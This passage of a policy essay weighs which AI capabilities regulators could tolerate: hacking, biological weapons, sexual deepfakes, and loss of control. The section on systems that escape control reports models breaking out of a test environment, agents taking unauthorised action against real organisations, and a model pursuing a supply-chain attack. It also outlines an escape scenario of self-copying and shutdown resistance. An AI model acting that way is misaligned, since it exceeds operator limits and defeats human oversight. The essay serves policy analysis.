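Maintainers had therefore fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The share of real flaws fixed is probably higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some were false alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

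Outside critics are harsher. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since September. It is unclear why the ledger shows far fewer fixes than Anthropic's own total.

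VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had found the flaws first, so the figure is weak evidence either way.

Labour is the bottleneck in fixing flaws. In May a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some of the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, businesses that used a weaker public model to repair their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

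Anthropic pays for much of the searching. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August the company promised $35 million in credits for open-source security and began giving business customers the findings of its stronger model, Mythos 5, but not access to it. Credits probably help a volunteer less than having a paid colleague would. Anthropic also works with a foundation that helps maintainers sort through reports.

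Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, worries in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that if AI companies decide whom to invite and on what terms, they take over partnerships that governments used to lead.

### Coordinated patching

The White House order of June 2026 gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would check newly found flaws, rank them and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days late. An official said it should also stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

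Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the programme mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything, and that at launch the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

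Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would endanger banks and national security, FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports. Bessent replied that Trump's AI order balanced innovation and safety well.

The order also provided no new money. Budget officials were to look for existing grant programmes that could support AI tools for finding flaws, and everything in the order was "subject to the availability of appropriations". Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are supposed to get help getting access to defensive tools, but Congress would have to fund anything substantial.

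The order did little to lengthen the buffer either. The former White House adviser David Sacks welcomed the final 30-day limit on the government's early access because developers could comply without delaying a release (Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026)). But the lack of delay is a drawback for a utility that needs time to prepare. The order also lets developers give trusted partners early access, but it sets no minimum period for that access.

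A patch protects nobody until someone installs it. In October Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in one monthly batch, compared with roughly 100 in a normal month, and credited AI with finding so many. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that system administrators have to test and install all these fixes. Help Net Security reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency surveyed IT service providers in the EU and found that 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes minutes.

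Ranking the flaws would help, because the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used includes only 26 of the more than 4,000 that Microsoft had published this year by October. But the list covers only past attacks, and cheaper attacks could make many more flaws worth using.

### DNA orders, stockpiles and disease monitoring

The equivalent measures in biology predate current AI models. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. Bernardi and colleagues classify this as avoidance, because it denies an attacker a necessary material. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 and bear the cost themselves or pass it on to customers.

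The US government has tried to make screening more widespread. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

Coverage is also patchy. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. AI can also redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) showed that such designs got past the screening software. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

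Screening thus has the same weakness as a ban on models, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. But DNA is a physical product that someone must make and deliver for each order, and legitimate customers lose little when a company checks their orders. Getting every supplier to screen orders would take legislation more than new technology.

Stockpiles depend on public money, and governments tend to neglect them between emergencies. The American stockpile gave out about 85 million high-grade masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic. The government never replaced most of them, and hospitals ran short in 2020. New vaccines take longer to supply than masks. The US authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine, which used mRNA, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500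 million.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has supported nationwide testing of sewage for viruses since 2020. Most of these tests detect only particular known viruses. To detect an engineered virus, laboratories would have to read all the genetic material in a sample, which costs much more.

Toner, who disclaims expertise in biosecurity, lists screening, protective equipment, vaccine research and monitoring as examples of the work a buffer should be used for. None of this work could be finished in seven months if it started from nothing.

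### How long a sector stays exposed

Suppose a sector such as water supply needs 24 months to upgrade its systems against a new hacking capability, and starts on the day a closed model first shows that capability. If an open-weight model has the same capability six to seven months later, the last company to finish upgrading is exposed for another 17 to 18 months.

Most companies finish sooner. If companies finish at a steady rate over the 24 months, more than a quarter are ready when the open-weight model arrives, and the average exposure across the sector is about six months. The table assumes a lag of 6.5 months and shows the effects of different changes.

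| Change | Exposure of the last company | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 months | 6.4 months |
| Open-weight release comes six months later | 11.5 months | 2.8 months |
| A forecast lets the work start six months earlier | 11.5 months | 2.8 months |
| The upgrade takes 18 months instead of 24 | 11.5 months | 3.7 months |
| Later release and earlier start together | 5.5 months | 0.6 months |

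A six-month delay shortens the longest exposure by a third but cuts the average by more than half, because it spares the companies that would have finished during those six months. This is a good argument for short restrictions, but only if the companies are working during the delay. If they start only when the open-weight model appears, the delay postpones the exposure without shortening it.

The 24 months are an assumption, and the real figure will vary by sector. A browser maker can repair a flaw in days, but Ji says that operators of critical infrastructure find it very difficult to patch at all.

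### Why the work may not get done

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have so far done poorly at building resilience. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and companies, and the US federal government has accumulated so many points at which someone can block a decision that presidents prefer to act alone. Restricting AI companies is easier, and it puts the burden on the firms that created the risk.

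The clearest example in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* is pandemic preparedness. In 2019 an international panel estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year, or $50 to $100 million a year for a country of 50 million people. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements since 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed, apparently because voters reward relief more than preparation. According to the paper, cybersecurity is worse off because the field has no tradition of modelling catastrophes.

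Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the timing of its effects will depend largely on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want governments to reform the institutions that would have to provide it.

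Their view that change is slow is less reassuring for security than for jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the earlier essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. A hospital does have to wait, so if organisations change slowly, defenders fall behind attackers even when both have the same model.

Small and poor organisations are likely to finish patching last. A bank can pay engineers to work through a thousand patches, while a village water company may have one part-time technician. In the example above, the companies exposed for 17 months would mostly be like the water company, so the average doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppliers can do part of the work for them. Microsoft extended free security updates for Windows 10 to October 2027, which protects people who haven't replaced old computers, with almost no effort on their part.

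Threats may also overlap. Suppose that a second hacking capability appears at the frontier six months after the first, needs its own 24-month upgrade, and reaches attackers after the same lag. If the same engineers must finish the first upgrade before starting the second, they complete the second in month 48. Attackers get the capability in month 12 or 13, so the last company to be upgraded is exposed for about three years. Measures that work against many kinds of attack, such as isolating important systems from the internet, avoid some of this delay.

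Toner doesn't claim the strategy will succeed. If AI advances very quickly and societies face several new threats, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil within a few years, Toner does not "particularly like our chances". Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner still thinks governments would do better to use whatever time they get than to try to restrict access indefinitely.

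### Tying tolerance to preparation

Promising to prepare for a capability does not by itself justify tolerating it. The third ban in the earlier table, which most attackers evade but which exempts nearly all defenders, had a net benefit of 14 when attackers would do 100 units of harm. If preparation halves that harm, the ban prevents only 15 units but still imposes a burden of 16 through enforcement and lost protection, so it is no longer worth having. A regulator that rejects the ban because it plans to prepare, and then does not prepare, has made the wrong choice, because the ban would still have had a net benefit of 14.

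Tolerance may still be right for other reasons if the regulator fails to prepare. A ban that would stop hardly any attackers would not stop more of them because the regulator was unprepared. But without preparation, the regulator is close to merely enduring the capability, and it cannot cite better measures to justify tolerance.

A rule could cover models that have not yet been released. If official tests showed that a new model crossed a set threshold, its developer would have to keep the weights private and serve only approved defenders for a period such as six months. The same result would also set deadlines for software makers to fix the most serious flaws the model finds and for infrastructure operators to install the fixes. A fund would pay for those who can't afford the work. A levy on frontier developers could supply the fund, under a law that releases the money automatically so that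 Congress need not vote on each new threat.

Some of these duties have precedents. American civilian agencies already have fixed deadlines, often two weeks, for repairing flaws that the government lists as known to have been exploited. Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. A legislature could extend the repair deadlines to large utilities and hospitals, though it would have to help them pay for the work.

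The restriction would need a firm end date. If it lasted until everyone was ready, the slowest water company could block a model indefinitely, and an agency that wanted a permanent ban could get one by neglecting its own work. One extension might be reasonable if an independent auditor found that particular duties were unfinished and that more time would help. The developer cannot patch a power station, so penalties after that point should fall on the operators and officials who missed their deadlines.

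The restriction should also lapse if someone abroad publishes an equally capable model, since withholding the first one would then protect few people. The duties to repair and prepare would become more urgent, so they should continue whether or not the restriction does.

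## Which capabilities could be tolerated and which could not

Restricting access to a new hacking ability for six months can help, because defenders can repair a lot of software in that time. The same delay would help much less against a new virus, since governments need longer than that to develop a vaccine and supply it to everyone. Regulators therefore have to judge each capability separately. Most of what they need to know is how bad the worst outcome is, whether people could reverse it, whether attackers or defenders gain more from access, what regulators can still enforce, and what lawful use a ban would take away.

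### Hacking

Between April and December 2026, AI models progressed from taking over a weakly defended simulated network to taking over a hardened one. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over the weakly defended network. That network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Mythos Preview failed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

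AISI then spent five months building the harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every run they completed. They had a goal but no instructions for reaching it, and they formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, Help Net Security reports. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

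The test was also easier than a real attack in other ways. The testers had switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest patches. The network also had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

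Tests on real software and hardware suggest that the best-protected targets are still safe. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39% of the challenges Irregular rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

The worst plausible attack would disable power, water or hospitals for long enough to kill people. In November 2026 the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*. A week later, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, left some of its services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it "AI-enabled". Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's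 *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though part of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

People can undo much of this damage by restoring computers from backups and restarting power stations, but they cannot recover stolen secrets or bring back a patient who died during an outage. A power cut lasting months would be much harder to recover from because so much else depends on electricity.

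Defenders have an advantage over hackers if they use it in time. They can test their own network with the same model before an attacker does, they know how the network is supposed to work, and they can change it. But in the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei rejected the claim in Microsoft's open letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. Which side gains more probably differs between organisations. A software company can install a fix the same day, but many of the IT service providers in the EU survey took months. Haigh now advises everyone to patch within hours.

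OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised tools, training and technical support for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. The six-month programme starts in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. It should help the organisations most likely to fall behind, provided they have someone to use the tools.

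A permanent ban on the hacking ability of today's models would soon fail. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra sometime in 2027. Regulators can still delay each new level of ability by a few months while defenders use it, but models keep improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight. At that rate, the tasks become about 2.4 times as long during a six-month delay, so defenders who spend it preparing for one generation of models will face a stronger one at the end.

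Regulators therefore have good reason to tolerate hacking abilities that open-weight models already have, and to restrict new hacking abilities only briefly. They could reasonably keep a model private for longer if it could cause a long, nationwide power failure before anyone could repair the flaws it used. However, their power to do so would still depend on the few other companies near the frontier.

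### Biological weapons

A released virus can spread to people on every continent, and nobody can recall it. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and someone who wanted to kill people could design a deadlier virus. The worst outcome is therefore far more serious than that of most cyberattacks. Experts disagree mainly about how much AI increases the chance of it.

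The largest trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 76 people with little laboratory experience to use only the internet. Another 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human help on five tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

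Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

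The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, so if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The results also do not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks.

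The results are even weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available to the participants only in the last two weeks, and 40% of the AI users never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People have since become more used to working with AI, and some newer tools make fewer errors with genetic sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

Results from computer-based tasks are more worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on a set of biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. About half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came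 from biological fields, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main laboratory techniques.

Developers have begun to test newer models, but mostly without laboratory work. Reflection, an AI developer, compared its Beam model with Kimi K3 by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the trial was too small for statistical significance and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models. For now, the best laboratory evidence concerns models more than a year old.

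Amodei argues that biology strongly favours attackers. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in a best case such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. Governments can shorten this time with stockpiles and early detection, but they cannot protect billions of people as quickly as a software company can patch a browser.

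The usual reply is that an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Hong and colleagues' results support this reply, since nearly all participants failed even in a well-stocked laboratory. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can also refuse suspicious orders. The physicist Steven Koonin regards this as a real chokepoint but warns that AI is weakening it by reducing the expertise an attacker needs and helping people design sequences that screening software does not recognise.

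This reply gives a reason to think an attack is less likely, but not that it would be less severe. If an engineered pandemic would kill ten million people, a ban that reduced the annual chance of one by 1 in 10,000 would save 1,000 lives a year on average. No trial of 153 people could detect such a small change, so a regulator who waits for statistical proof will probably wait too long. But the same reasoning would justify banning almost anything that might help a bioterrorist, including textbooks, unless the regulator also counts what people would lose under the ban.

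Biologists would lose little if the ban covered only open-weight models that can help make a virus more dangerous. Most never need such help, and those who do could use a closed model after proving who they are. A ban on all advanced biology in open-weight models would hinder research much more, because researchers also use these models to study proteins and develop drugs. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, though further training might undo it. Such filtering could let developers publish models with the useful capabilities but not the dangerous ones.

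The case for tolerance is weak for models that give detailed help with biological weapons. Regulators can still stop the handful of companies that train the strongest models from publishing one with this capability, and few lawful users would notice its absence. If such a model is already in circulation, regulators can do little about the copies, and screening DNA orders becomes more important.

### Sexual deepfakes

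On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on nudification apps. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. EU legislators had added it to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July, even though anyone with a suitable computer can make the same pictures without an app by running an open-weight image model.

These pictures can do severe and lasting harm to the person in them, though they do not threaten civilisation. Websites can delete a picture and courts can punish whoever made it, but the victim can never be sure that every copy is gone. Access to the apps does not help victims protect themselves, whereas a hospital might need a hacking model to find its own security weaknesses.

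A ban on the apps also takes almost nothing from lawful users, because artists and film-makers can work with consenting adults and ordinary image tools. The protection lost in the net-benefit formula is close to zero, so the ban is worthwhile even if many offenders evade it.

The ban is only days old, so no one has measured its effect yet. Earlier action against similar services suggests that it will reduce casual use. In April 2024 the British government announced plans to make creating sexual deepfakes a crime. Within days, before Parliament had passed anything, two of the largest deepfake pornography sites blocked visitors from Britain. Visitors could still get round the block with a VPN.

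In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. But in July 2025 the publication *Indicator* found that 85 such sites together still averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. It also found that 62 of them used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, so a regulator could interrupt many of them through two American companies.

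Convenience seems to matter a great deal. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Most users could presumably have found another tool, but having one built into a website they already visited made abuse much easier. A law that removes easy tools can therefore prevent much of the harm, because each person who gives up spares a victim.

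The EU's ban is less effective against determined offenders and people who make pictures at home. The AI Act mostly regulates companies and organisations, and generally exempts individuals using AI for purely personal purposes. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent by June 2027. The ban restricts the supply of apps, and the directive complements it by punishing people who publish the results.

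Legislators still have to decide how far to extend such a ban. An app that advertises fake nudes has one obvious purpose, but a general image model can produce the same pictures after someone modifies it. Making publishers of image models responsible for every modification would threaten a lot of lawful work. But a narrower ban would miss modified open-weight models, which Casper and colleagues found are the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

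### Systems that escape control or automate AI research

An AI system that escaped human control would be dangerous even if nobody meant to misuse it. It might copy itself to computers its developer could not reach and resist attempts to shut it down. In the worst case, people could permanently lose control of their future, or die out. Automated AI research could make a loss of control happen sooner, because AI systems that design better AI systems might improve faster than people could check them. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

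Small losses of control have already occurred. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own hacking evaluations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target gets from others. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. These models acted outside the limits their operators had set, but people stopped them, so these cases do not show that a model could escape for good.

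The claim that a ban would be unenforceable is weaker for AI that can run AI research alone, because this ability does not yet exist in full. Whoever first builds such a system will probably need one of the world's largest computing clusters, which only a few companies have, so a ban could target those frontier companies. Until someone builds the first system, trailing companies also have no stronger model to copy through distillation.

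This advantage shrinks. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for such a system by two-thirds every year. A developer would need only about a tenth as much after two years, and about a hundredth after four. To keep preventing such a system, a limit on the largest training runs would then have to cover many more data centres, which would turn the frontier rule into a ban on a fixed capability.

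Burnham wants governments to agree that people must always retain control of AI, and plans to pursue this when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called recursive self-improvement "imminent" and said no country could make AI safe alone, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.

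A ban on release would come too late to prevent a loss of control, because a company can lose control of a model during a test, or use it to automate its research, without ever releasing it. A law would have to restrict training and internal use, and it would need a test that identifies a dangerous system before it becomes too capable to contain. "Superintelligent" is a poor threshold for that test, because a system might escape or speed up AI research without surpassing people at everything.

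### Whether governments could verify a halt

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI an extreme danger. They judge that, of 35 measures, 15 face no technical obstacle, 12 need significant work and eight have no working prototype.

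| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| No technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, requiring developers to report capabilities, limiting open-weight releases |
| Significant work needed | Protecting weights from theft, defining dangerous levels of capability, identifying which data centres to monitor |
| No working prototype of the whole | Chips that report their location or enforce rules, models that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes |

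Most published plans for a halt depend on at least some measures in the last row. Barnett and colleagues also propose a simpler plan, which is to stop making advanced AI chips. Chip factories are expensive, large and fragile, and there are only dozens of the most advanced ones. Rival governments could check whether a factory was running by watching it by satellite and measuring its electricity use. The plan works best if governments adopt it early, because it leaves existing chips in use.

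Some supporters of a halt argue that stopping AI would be easier than regulating it. If the United States and China allowed some AI development, each would have to check that the other's chips were doing only permitted work. They would also have to agree on what was permitted, and on tests that neither side could train its models to pass. Either side could still break the agreement within days by using its chips for forbidden work. If they dismantled the chips and factories instead, a violator would need years to rebuild them, giving the other side time to respond without going to war.

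The argument is convincing about verification, since an inspector can more easily tell whether a factory is closed than what a million chips are computing. It is weaker as a case for the policy, because a halt of this kind would also end much of the lawful development of AI, including medical research and better defences against hackers. Governments would have less reason to sign such an agreement than one that let them keep these benefits.

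Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that governments could not verify limits on AI development at all. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and rare materials, which inspectors can find. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but suppliers can flag dangerous DNA orders, and a government planning an attack might vaccinate its own people first. Koonin thinks AI leaves no comparable traces. From outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds.

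Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers. Nobody could reliably detect that training, but the model is tiny by current standards, and China's draft export rule starts at two trillion parameters. Inspectors could probably find the buildings where companies train frontier models, even if they could not tell from outside what the chips were doing. Who is right therefore depends partly on how much computation a dangerous system needs. Koonin is right if a small cluster is enough, but if it takes one of the largest, governments can count those clusters and put inspectors inside them.

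Koonin also doubts that countries would keep such an agreement. AI brings military power as well as economic growth, so each government has a strong reason to cheat, and democracies would find it harder than authoritarian states to cheat in secret. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American officials and companies want a bigger lead over China before they slow down, but nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how big a lead would be enough. Without an agreed figure, the US can postpone any restriction indefinitely.

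Both sides accept that governments would struggle to verify partial limits on development. Supporters of a halt conclude that governments should stop development altogether, while Koonin argues for stronger defences, mandatory openness from domestic companies and keeping the United States ahead. Koonin still favours international bans on a few narrow uses where countries would give up little by complying, such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons.

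If an AI system escaped, defences would be a poor substitute for control. A hospital can prepare for a known kind of attack, but nobody knows how to prepare society for an opponent that improves faster than its defenders. Regulators have only a few companies to watch for now, so tolerance would mean giving up a power they still have. They could require companies to get permission before letting AI run their research without human supervision, and put inspectors inside the companies to check. One country could adopt these rules alone, but it would gain only as much time as its lead over its rivals.

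### Harms too grave to tolerate at any probability

Someone might object that governments should forbid anything with the slightest chance of causing human extinction, whatever its benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive accepts a weaker version of this idea. It treats an industrial accident that could kill 50 people or more as intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed five million people would be tolerable only if it was likely to happen less than once in 500 million years. No developer could prove that about an AI model, so requiring proof would in practice amount to a ban.

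HSE's limit for grave harms is very low, but not zero. A limit of zero would rule out both banning advanced AI and not banning it, because either choice can carry a small chance of catastrophe. A government that bans it, for example, might lose the tool that would have stopped a natural pandemic. The government would therefore still have to compare the probability of catastrophe under each choice.

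Irreversible harm deserves extra weight. After most disasters, people can investigate the cause and change the rules, as engineers do after a plane crash, but after extinction nobody would be left to do so. This is a good reason to wait for better evidence when waiting would do little harm, and to require developers to show that a system is safe rather than require regulators to show that it is dangerous.

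In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary materials. If only one person in ten million wanted to use it, the world would have about 800 such people.

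Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes fundamentally. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and they cannot reliably solve problems that require every country to cooperate. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

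If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, slowing down dangerous inventions may help, but he doubts that anyone could hold all of them back forever. Changing people's motives would help only if it worked on practically everyone. That leaves much stronger policing and much stronger world government. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs of forbidden activity, and officials step in before anyone finishes building a weapon.

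Such surveillance would itself be a grave danger, because whoever ran it could identify every opponent and crush every protest before it began. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that past totalitarian states weakened partly because new leaders changed course and citizens could see that people lived better elsewhere. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and better technology might help it keep its leaders loyal to the system. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance of a lasting totalitarian world government within the next thousand years.

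Bostrom acknowledges this danger and does not propose to build the panopticon now. The disagreement is about which risk is greater, and nobody has good estimates of either. Tyranny may be as irreversible as a catastrophe, so the gravity of the harm alone cannot settle the question. Someone who would accept total surveillance to prevent a 1% chance of disaster has to believe that the surveillance carries a smaller risk of something comparably bad.

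For AI, much depends on when governments act. While only a few companies can build a dangerous system, governments can watch those companies and leave everyone else alone. Once anyone can run one at home, only something close to Bostrom's panopticon would stop every misuse. Barnett and colleagues likewise argue that controls imposed after deployment would have to be much more invasive. But early controls can expand. The controls they list include limits on home computers and surveillance of AI researchers, in case better methods make dangerous systems cheap to build. A legislature that restricts frontier AI could rule out such measures in the same law, and accept that the restriction may stop working when the technology becomes cheap.

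### The four capabilities compared

The biggest difference between hacking and biological weapons is who benefits from access. Deepfakes stand out because banning them takes away little. The last row gives the main disagreement about each capability.

| Question | Hacking | Biological weapons | Sexual deepfakes | Loss of control and automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst outcome? | Long failures of power, water or health care, with many deaths | A pandemic that kills millions | Severe harm to individual victims, on a large scale | Permanent loss of human control, or extinction |
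| Can people reverse it? | Mostly, though not deaths or stolen secrets | No, although vaccines can limit it | Only partly, because copies survive | Probably not |
| Who gains more from access? | Defenders who can patch quickly; attackers where patching is slow | Attackers | Attackers | No clear attacker; developers gain, and everyone bears the risk |
| What can regulators still enforce? | Short delays at the frontier | Limits on publishing new models, and DNA screening | Rules for apps, hosts and people who share pictures | Rules for the few companies at the frontier |
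| What lawful use would a ban take away? | A great deal of security work | Little, if the ban is narrow | Almost none | Faster research, including in medicine and AI safety |
| Where do experts disagree? | Microsoft expects broad access to help defenders; Amodei thinks it may well help attackers more | Whether materials and skill will remain a serious obstacle as models improve | How far to hold publishers of general image models responsible | Barnett and colleagues think governments could verify a halt; Koonin thinks they could not |
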